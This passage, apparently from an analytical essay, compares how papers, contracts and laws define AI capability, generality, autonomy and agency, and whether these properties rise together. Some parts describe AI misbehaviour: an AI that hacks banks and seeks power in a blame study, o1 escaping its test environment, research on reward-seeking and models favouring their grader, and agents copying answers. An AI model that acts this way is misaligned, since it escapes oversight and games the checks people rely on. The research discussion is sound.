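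The autonomy scale partly measures generality. A system at level 1 automates a single task, one at level 3 does most tasks independently, and one at level 5 does all of them without oversight. A thermostat could be rated level 1 because it automates a single task, or level 5 because it does its only task without oversight. The scale works better for a car or an office assistant, because people roughly agree on which tasks to count.

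The scale for goal complexity is also hard to apply. Level 3 requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. AlphaGo gets a 2 because it pursues one unified goal, even though that goal is extremely difficult and Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe.

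Skill hardly affects the profile. A Go program that played at a beginner's level but ran the same way as AlphaGo would get nearly the same scores, although AlphaGo could beat it every time.

Most of the scores describe a deployment more than a model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that a model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools, and their row for Claude applies only when the model has tools. Test results can also depend on the surrounding software. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires agents to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A profile should therefore state which tools and permissions the system had.

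### Varying autonomy and calling it agency

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) adopt Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent for experiments on whom people hold responsible when an AI system is involved in a harmful outcome. They say they use the terms agency and autonomy "almost interchangeably" because autonomy is the only part of agency that they vary in their scenarios.

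In one experiment, participants read a story in which a user and an AI system cause financial losses by hacking bank accounts. There were three versions, each with just over 50 participants. With "low agency", the user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks. With "medium agency", the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. With "high agency", the AI decides by itself to seek power and then to hack banks to pay for it. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100:

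| Version | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Carro and Lagnado take the shift from the user to the AI as a sign that autonomy matters. But the versions differ in who chooses the means and the goal. The AI carries out the hacking by itself in all of them, so autonomy in the sense of operating without people hardly changes.

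The user's conduct also changes between the first two versions, from ordering a crime to making an innocent request. That could explain much of the shift, since most people would blame the user less for an innocent request, whatever they thought of the AI. The last two versions are a cleaner comparison because the user's request is innocent in both. The ratings barely change between them, even though the AI acquires a goal nobody gave it.

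People's judgments about causation also depend on how they view the parties. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model and a separate agentic component, and participants judged the agentic component to be more of a cause.

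Carro and Lagnado found that people blame an AI system more when it has more "agency", in their sense of the word. Even if a newspaper reported this accurately, many readers would probably think of a system that plans better or persists longer, which the experiment did not test.

### AGI in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition has to decide how to interpret almost every word in it.

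"Highly autonomous" could describe how people use a system or what it could do on its own if they let it. The two readings differ for a system that can do nearly every job better than people but must ask its owner to approve each action. Such a system is already AGI if the phrase describes what it could do, but if the phrase describes use, it becomes AGI only when the owner drops that requirement.

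"Outperform humans" sets a level of capability without specifying which humans. An accounting program might do better than the average adult and worse than the average accountant. "Most" sets the generality, but a system could qualify or not depending on whether one counts occupations, hours worked or wages.

The phrase "economically valuable work" determines which tasks count. It excludes caring for one's own parents but includes the same care when a nurse does it for pay. AI may also change which tasks count. If a machine can translate a document for almost nothing, translation will make up a smaller share of the economy, and the work that remains valuable will increasingly be work that machines can't do. A system could then keep improving without getting much closer to the threshold.

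The plural "systems" leaves open whether a single system has to do all this. Thousands of specialised programs, each able to do only one job, might together outperform people at most work, but few people would call such a collection a general intelligence.

This definition mainly requires capability and generality, with autonomy as an extra condition. It does not mention agency, so a system that followed fixed procedures would qualify if it could somehow do the jobs. A system that solved the hardest problems in mathematics but could not run a shop or repair a roof would not qualify.

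### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

For several years, a lot of money depended on this definition. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019 until its apparent end in April 2026. Together with later disclosures, this gives the following history:

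| Agreement | How to tell that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A system meets a definition almost identical to the Charter's |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems are able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it |
| April 2026 | The question no longer affects payments |

The wording of the 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, which reproduces an item from The Verge, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that meets the Charter's other conditions. Because "system" is singular, the definition excludes the collection of specialists, unless a court would treat them all as one system.

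The Information, a technology news site, revealed the profit test in December 2024. The $100 billion was roughly the maximum total profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors. Profit doesn't measure any of the four properties. A narrow advertising system could earn that much, and a system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold something similar at cost.

According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, however, the parties added the profit test to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. With both conditions required, the advertising system would not count as AGI. The system that could do every job might not either, because its earnings would depend on prices and competitors as well as its capability. The threshold also looked distant, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

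*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the next version, which added a requirement that an expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can resolve a dispute about evidence, but its members would still have needed to agree on what "highly autonomous" and "most" meant. The companies also limited how much depended on the panel by having Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

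The chief executives of both companies had already expressed doubts about the idea. According to The Decoder, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition and the process remained the same. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, in OpenAI's words, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence, which is no longer exclusive, runs through 2032. These dates are much easier to enforce than the definition, which combines three properties without saying how to measure any of them. Willison concludes, and The Decoder reports, that the clause is gone.

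AGI Society examines two statements from September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that AGI had been reached. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test. To support their claims under the Charter's definition, they would need evidence about most kinds of paid work and about how much human help the system needs, which a single benchmark score does not provide.

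### Aguirre's three properties

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence". Aguirre reserves the term for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to capability. Aguirre argues that people should not build such systems for now and should instead build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties.

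This definition has an advantage over the Charter's because it makes clear why a system doesn't meet it. AlphaFold is highly competent but narrow. A self-driving car operates without a driver but can do little except drive. A chatbot may be competent and general, but it acts only in response to messages.

The chatbot is the difficult case because a developer can put the same model in a scaffold, give it tools and remove the approval steps. That may be enough to turn a permitted system into the kind Aguirre wants to prevent. Generality and competence are much harder to add to AlphaFold. A rule based on all three properties therefore has to cover what people could easily do with a model as well as what its first developer did.

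Aguirre's definition also doesn't list agency separately. Suppose a company has a very capable general model answer a million customers' letters overnight, with nobody reading the replies. The model works without people and on a wide range of subjects, but it doesn't pursue any goal from one letter to the next. On a literal reading, it could meet all three conditions. Yet it would be far less likely to resist a shutdown than an agent working towards a long-term goal, and loss of control is the danger Aguirre is most concerned about. Including the pursuit of goals in "autonomy" would exclude this model, but the word would then cover two properties.

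### Autonomy and generality in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses autonomy to define an AI system and generality to define a general-purpose AI model.

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The preamble explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, so this condition excludes very little. Adaptation is optional, which leaves inference as the main condition that separates AI systems from other software.

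A thermostat with one fixed rule operates independently of people but falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of AI, because people wrote the whole rule. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition also exclude a traditional chess program that searches through moves and evaluates positions with rules of thumb. AlphaGo, which learned from games, would fall inside the definition. Both programs can play equally independently, but the law would treat only AlphaGo as AI, so autonomy isn't what separates them. The distinction is sensible if the lawmakers were worried about learned behaviour that nobody wrote down.

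Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks or what level of competence. Its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, should qualify. The Commission's later guidelines instead use the amount of training computation and the ability to generate language, images or video.

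Size is easy to check but measures generality only indirectly. A small model that can translate, summarise and write code may fall below the threshold, while a very large model may do only one thing. The Commission recognises the second problem and says, for example, that a model that only transcribes speech would not count as general-purpose, however much computation was used to train it.

The Act sensibly treats autonomy as a property of systems and generality as a property of models, since the company that builds a product decides how much supervision the product gets, while the range of tasks it can do depends more on the model inside. But an annex on which models pose systemic risk puts both properties into one criterion for models, along with the ability to learn new tasks and the tools a model can use. The criterion measures generality by the number of tasks a model can do without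 further training. Two models could meet it for different reasons, and an assessor who looked only at a model would not know how much autonomy its users will give it.

"Agentic AI" has no comparable definition in European or American law. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found only one governance framework dedicated to it, which Singapore released in January 2026. The framework describes agentic AI as systems that use AI agents to plan over several steps towards specified objectives. According to the framework, there is no consensus on what an agent is, but agents usually plan and act with some independence to achieve a goal the user has defined.

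Singapore's description relies mainly on agency. It would probably exclude a chatbot that answers one question at a time, as its drafters presumably intended. The phrase about a user's goal is more of a problem, because an agent that had learned in training to pursue approval from an automated grader, against its user's wishes, would not fit the description well, even though regulators would have good reason to worry about it.

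### Weapons that select their own targets

Military definitions of autonomy are narrower because they concern particular decisions. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition includes weapons that an operator can override. On Feng and colleagues' scale, that operator counts as an observer who can switch the system off.

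The directive's definition requires no learning, generality or intelligence. It fits some guns that have defended ships against incoming missiles since the 1980s, which can detect a missile, track it and fire without anyone choosing it as a target. Landmines also nearly fit the definition, since they explode without an operator choosing whom to harm, but the directive excludes them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which uses a similar definition, regards mines as a rudimentary kind of autonomous weapon.

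A far more sophisticated weapon can fall outside the definition. A drone might find a vehicle, identify it, plan an approach and ask an operator to confirm the target. Under the directive, this drone is only semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target. But if the operator has five seconds to decide and approves every request, they may have little effect on what the drone attacks. The directive addresses this with a separate requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

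Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for years, and many want international rules. Anyone drafting such rules will have to choose a definition of these weapons.

A definition based on how a weapon selects its targets would cover both the old ship guns and the newest drones, and the drafters could then exempt purely defensive uses. A definition that required the weapon to learn or adapt would exclude the guns, but it would also exclude a drone with fixed rules that attacked anything shaped like a truck.

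## Whether the properties rise together

Many people expect AI systems to become more agentic and autonomous as they become more capable. They may have any of three reasons. One property may logically require another, so that no system could have the first without the second. Training a system to have one property may tend to produce another as a side effect. Or customers may pay more for the properties together, in which case companies will combine them even if they could build them separately.

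A single counterexample can refute the claim that one property requires another. AlphaFold, for instance, is extremely capable without being general, so capability doesn't require generality. But AlphaFold has little bearing on claims that training or markets tend to make the properties rise together, because a tendency allows for exceptions. Whether those claims are true depends on how models change during training and what people choose to buy.

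### Tools that advise and agents that act

The best-known case for separating capability from agency is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, and objected that it seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, his example of a tool, scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that would lead it to trick the driver.

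In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky expected the same of AGI. An AGI that only advised people could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than one that acted.

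Being good at finding routes doesn't require the ability to act, since Google Maps would be no better at it if it could also steer the car. Capability and the ability to act seem harder to separate in tasks where a system has to act to find the answer. Someone who debugs complex software usually has to run it, see what breaks and try again, so a tool that could only read the code would probably do worse.

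The main objection to Karnofsky's proposal is that if a programmer can replace "carry out the action" with "display the action", someone else can change it back. The scaffolds around language models do more or less this.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may recommend being made into an agent. Its owner might ask for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. The AI system may be the most effective of those resources, so the best plan could well be to put it in charge. A tool can give this advice without wanting anything. The owner can refuse it, but an owner who always took good advice would end up with an agent.

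### Why agents might outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen replies to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent.

The commercial argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a person's checks take up a share $h$ of the time needed for each decision, and better software makes everything else $s$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

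$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

If a person's checks take up half of a process's time, better software can't make the process more than twice as fast. If the checks take up a tenth of the time and the rest becomes nine times faster, the whole process becomes five times faster, but the checks now take up half of the remaining time. So as the software improves, its owner gains more by removing the person.

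Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that most customers never wanted advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to be at their destination.

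These arguments are about markets and are strongest where speed matters most, as in high-frequency trading. They matter much less for a decision that takes a committee three months. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Utah's prescribing pilot began cautiously, with acne creams, but is removing prior approval in stages. In Anthropic's deployment data, experienced users approved actions automatically more often, which also fits Gwern's prediction.

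On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system learns more if it can choose its own data and decide where to use its computation. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If it gets results from random temperatures, it will need about a thousand of them. If it can choose to test the midpoint of the remaining range each time, it needs only ten, because each test halves the range and $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

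Gwern gives AlphaGo as one example. DeepMind first trained it to predict human players' moves, then had it play against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. Another example is a robot arm. If the arm made long sequences of random movements, it would hardly ever grip anything, so a record of them would contain almost nothing to learn from. But it can improve if it repeats and varies its most promising attempts.

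Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do, and sometimes more, because the agent can always choose not to act. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The proof covers only how well the two can perform, so a buyer who worries about what an agent might do by mistake could still reasonably prefer the tool.

Gwern's argument about intelligence defines action too broadly. It counts even a neural network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on. The melting-point program gains a great deal by choosing its tests, yet it follows one fixed rule and has about as much agency as a thermostat. So Gwern gives good reasons to think that capability benefits from letting systems choose data and computation, but weaker reasons to expect systems that pursue outcomes in the outside world. Language models also acquired most of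 their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text they did not choose. Developers have since relied on reinforcement learning to make them good at long tasks, which is closer to what Gwern expected.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a way to get generality without a general agent. Many AI services would each do a bounded task, and some would develop new services. Together they could eventually do almost anything people asked for, although no single service could.

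Drexler's example of a bounded service is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its job is over once it has produced the text. If developers trained it for both quality and efficiency, training would penalise any computation it used on other plans. Drexler therefore expects training that strongly optimises a system for a bounded task to make it more focused on that task.

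Drexler similarly argues that an AI adviser rewarded for how well things turn out for its clients may learn to manipulate their decisions. Developers can instead reward it for predicting what would follow from each option, so that it gains nothing by steering clients towards a particular option.

In discussing markets, Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Armies and traders have strong reasons to let AI systems make decisions that depend on fast reactions, even when this is risky. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave time for people to evaluate advice, so there is less to gain by handing them over. This fits Amdahl's law, because a week of human discussion adds little time to a two-year plan.

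The main objection to Drexler is that developers have instead built general models. Companies sell these models, and customers use the same one to translate letters, write code and run agents. One model is simpler to maintain than thousands of specialised services. Many jobs also require several services. Organising a conference, for example, involves travel, catering, contracts and a budget, and a person or system has to keep track of the overall aim and adjust the other arrangements if the venue cancels.

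A defender of Drexler could reply that a general model provides a bounded service whenever it answers a single question. Drexler also expected people to want some systems that plan and act. But the division between tactics and strategy may be harder to maintain. Agents at Google DeepMind already choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model, which could count as either.

A collection of bounded services might still start to behave like an agent, and Drexler says researchers need to study the conditions for avoiding this. His proposal shows that generality doesn't logically require agency in any one system, but it gives less assurance about what the services would do together.

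### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues, proposes building a "Scientist AI" that understands the world extremely well but doesn't try to change it.

The system has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data and estimates how probable each theory is. The other answers questions by taking all of these theories into account, weighted by their probability:

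$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, data})=\sum_T P(T\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},T)$$

Suppose a patient's infection has a 70% chance of being bacterial, in which case a drug will cure it 90% of the time, and a 30% chance of being viral, in which case the patient recovers 20% of the time. The system should report a 69% chance of recovery with the drug, and it has no goal that depends on whether the patient takes it.

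Bengio and colleagues also propose that the system treat what people write as something to explain. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person would, so it may pick up people's aims along with their knowledge. If a company claims on its website that its product is safe, a Scientist AI should consider that the company may believe this or may just want to sell the product.

Scientists could use such a system to interpret results and generate hypotheses. It could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

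As with Karnofsky's tools, the main problem is what people could build around the predictor. A scaffold could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to bring about some result, carry out that action and feed back what happened. The predictor would still have no goals, but it would be part of a capable agent. Bengio and colleagues' design therefore needs controls on how people use it, and a company that ignored those controls might gain an advantage.

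Gwern's argument about learning applies too. Only experiments can answer some questions, and a system that had to wait for people to run each one could fall behind an agent with its own laboratory. The size of this handicap is unclear and probably varies by field. In mathematics, for example, a system can do most of its work on a computer.

### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that one kind of generality requires knowledge. An agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The paper responds to an old dispute. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to the world without representing it.

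Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on that goal and what has happened so far. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence, such as a robot carrying out a repair in ten steps, or as alternatives, such as the robot either repairing the machine or finding an engineer.

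If $n$ is the greatest number of steps in the goals and $\delta$ is the failure rate, the agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. Anyone who knows how the agent responds to different goals can then work out an estimate of $p$ whose error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a researcher who doesn't know this figure wants to extract it from an agent. The researcher tells the agent that the button will be pressed ten times and offers it a bet on whether the door will open more than six times or at most six. The agent bets by first stepping left or right. A competent agent bets on more than six, which has a 65% chance. If the researcher changes the number to seven, the agent switches to "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. The researcher can infer from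 the switch that the door opens about seven times in ten, although the agent never reported a probability.

For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Steps in the longest goals | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.07 |

An agent with a 90% failure rate on goals of 1,001 steps must know roughly as much as one with a 10% failure rate on goals of 101 steps. But an agent can do well without knowing much about very rare events, because the error can be large compared with their small probabilities.

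The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities stay the same over time and that the agent can get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes irreversible mistakes, which matter greatly in the real world. The agent must also have at least two actions, see the whole state and always respond the same way to the same history and goal. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to cover randomness and agents that see only part of the state. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on trained agents that strongly violated the assumption about competence, and still recovered accurate models.

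Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities if it only has to reach goals with its next action. So success requires knowledge of the probabilities only when goals take several steps.

A "general" agent here is one that can reach many goals in one environment, so a warehouse robot could qualify even if it could do nothing outside the warehouse. The theorem doesn't require the agent to store its knowledge in any particular form. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain the same information, even if nothing in it looked like a model of the warehouse.

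The theorem doesn't link generality to wants, because the goals come from outside the agent. The same knowledge helps the robot whether someone asks it to fill a shelf or empty it. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, not that it has consistent preferences. The proof also doesn't work in reverse, since a system could have an excellent model of the warehouse and use it only to answer questions, as Bengio and colleagues intend.

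### What varied training favours

Training might produce agency or wants even if capability doesn't require them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence of agency, since the model found another way when the usual one failed. It is weaker evidence of a want, because the model was still trying to complete its assigned task.

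Researchers have started to study such effects mathematically. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. The method lets people test arguments that have mostly been verbal.

A simpler calculation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how this kind of selection can work. Its developers use a training method in which a model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens the attempts that earn more reward than average. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and $g$ how much better those attempts do than the others. If $L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, $\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, then

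$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that describes how fast the model learns. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than an equally profitable one that appears in half of them, because training has fewer examples to strengthen. The developers estimated the constant from one run and reused it for others. They could predict changes more accurately from a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together than from the frequency alone.

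The formula shows why the variety of training might matter. Suppose a trick that works in only one training environment appears in 1% of attempts there. A more general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, works everywhere but appears in only 0.1% of attempts. If both earn the same reward and all the training is in one environment, the trick will become common about ten times sooner. If the developer instead divides the same amount of training among a hundred environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only a hundredth of the practice. The general strategy is practiced in all of them, so it becomes common about ten times sooner than the tricks.

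*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to reach a similar hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts very rare, if training is varied enough. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. In the simplified calculation above, a strategy that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments.

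Planning ahead, rereading the instructions and checking the work also help in many environments. Varied training could therefore make a model more capable, more general and more agentic without making it care about its grader. Which strategies training reinforces most depends on how common they are at the start and how much reward they earn, and developers can influence both.

How often a model cheats is a poor guide to whether it seeks reward. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a system can exploit its reward without thinking about it. In a well-known case, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points, though it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without cheating, for example if it considers faking a test result but decides against it because the grader would probably notice.

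The experimental evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that an OpenAI model increasingly favoured its grader as reinforcement learning continued. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after this training. The two models differ in many ways, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because neither changed the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same. Training several copies of one model in this way could test it.

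### Which pairs are tied

The arguments and examples give a different answer for each pair of properties:

| Pair | Does one require the other? | Do training or markets bring them together? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and generality | No | Increasingly, as general models take on specialist work |
| Capability and autonomy | Only if the system has to cope alone | Yes, because human checks slow down good systems |
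| Capability and agency | On long tasks where plans fail, but not on short ones | Yes, through training on such tasks and demand for results |
| Generality and agency | No | Probably, if the training is varied |
| Autonomy and agency | No | Yes, for work in unpredictable conditions |
| Generality and autonomy | No | Not clearly |

The strongest link is between capability and agency on long tasks, where plans often go wrong. The two are linked partly by definition, because recovering from failure is part of both doing these tasks well and being agentic.

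Most of the other links between the properties depend on how people build and use AI systems, so people can weaken them. A law that required prior approval for certain decisions would reduce a system's autonomy without making it less capable, though it would slow the work down. If developers found that training on varied tasks encouraged reward-seeking, they could train a model on a narrower set, but the model would probably be less general.

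None of the arguments here implies that an AI system needs wants to have any of the four properties. Training may still produce wants, and the results from OpenAI's model and Olmo 3 suggest that whether it does depends on the details of the training.

Greater generality may even make it harder to give a system autonomy. A system that does only a few things is easier to test thoroughly, and so safer to leave unsupervised. A regulator would find it much harder to drop prior approval for a system that could prescribe anything than for Utah's, which is limited to a few skin treatments.

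## Evidence that tells the properties apart

A company may replace its coding agent and find that the new one finishes twice as many tasks a week. The new model may be better at programming (capability) or more likely to keep trying when a command fails (agency). The company may also have stopped making engineers approve each step (autonomy). Any of these would raise the number of finished tasks, so we can't tell from the count alone which property has increased.

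To find out, the company has to change one of them and hold the others fixed. For example, it could run both models under the same approval rules, or run the new model with and without approvals. Feng and colleagues do this with their imaginary research agent, keeping its model and tools the same while changing the user's role.

It also helps to write down each explanation's predictions before running a test. Suppose two engineers, Priya and Tom, disagree about an agent that keeps working when something goes wrong. Priya thinks it is pursuing the user's task, and Tom thinks it is trying to pass the automatic tests. Both expect it to keep going in 90% of ordinary runs, so those runs can't settle the disagreement. They agree to cancel the task halfway through ten new runs. Priya predicts that the agent will stop 95% of the time, while Tom predicts only 40%, because the tests are still there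 to pass. If the agent stops in nine of the ten runs, that result is about 200 times as likely under Priya's prediction as under Tom's. Without a recorded prediction, Tom could easily decide afterwards that an agent trying to pass the tests would have stopped too.

Many models now have a setting for reasoning effort, and raising it changes how an agent works as well as how long it works. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares the same models at different settings. At higher effort, agents looked up existing answers more often and checked their own work more, but neither change reliably improved the results. On a corrected version of a programming benchmark, all eight models made more checks at the highest setting than at the lowest, even on tasks they failed at both settings. A higher score at a higher setting may therefore come from a copied answer.

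### Ability that a model leaves unused

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from capability by measuring both on the same kind of work. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A model that fails because it lacks an ability can therefore be fully goal-directed, while one that has the ability but doesn't use it can't. Their measure is

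$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{score from full use of capabilities}-\text{random score}}$$

A result of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A negative result means it did worse than chance, and a result above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model writes short commands to measure, pick up or stack a block. Measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the model can repeat them any number of times.

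| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities that the researchers test separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights and choosing the best |
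| Plan and execute | Choose a division and build it, despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia | The same three, and building a stated arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

The separate tests show how well the model could do on the whole task. For information gathering, Everitt and colleagues took the blocks' true heights and added errors the same model had made when asked only to estimate one block's height. They picked the two blocks with the tallest resulting estimates and added up their true heights. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the average was the tower height the model could reach if it measured as carefully within the larger task as it did in isolation. For the random score, they stacked two randomly chosen blocks.

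Careful measurement considerably reduces errors. If two blocks are 7.5 and 8 cm tall, a model that measures each once will misjudge which is taller about 32% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces the error rate to about 9%.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks first, but the margins of error include a full score.

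The most common problem was that the models took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead without them.

Goal-directedness scores depended on how a model's performance on a task compared with what its results on the separate parts predicted, not on performance alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a stated arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their scores. No model did the combined task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because their performance was close to what was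 predicted.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also had them build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, to see whether they would start again. Apart from the Gemini models, those that had scored higher for goal-directedness were more likely to rebuild. This suggests the measure captures something fairly stable about a model, at least in tasks with blocks.

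Conversation length does not fully explain the poor results on larger tasks. Many models become less accurate in long conversations, so Everitt and colleagues tested this explanation by having the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than they did on the whole task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse in some settings.

On the information-gathering task, they also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved the towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks, but the encouraged model still fell short of the level its abilities allowed. This experiment used only one model and one task.

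### How a weaker builder can score higher

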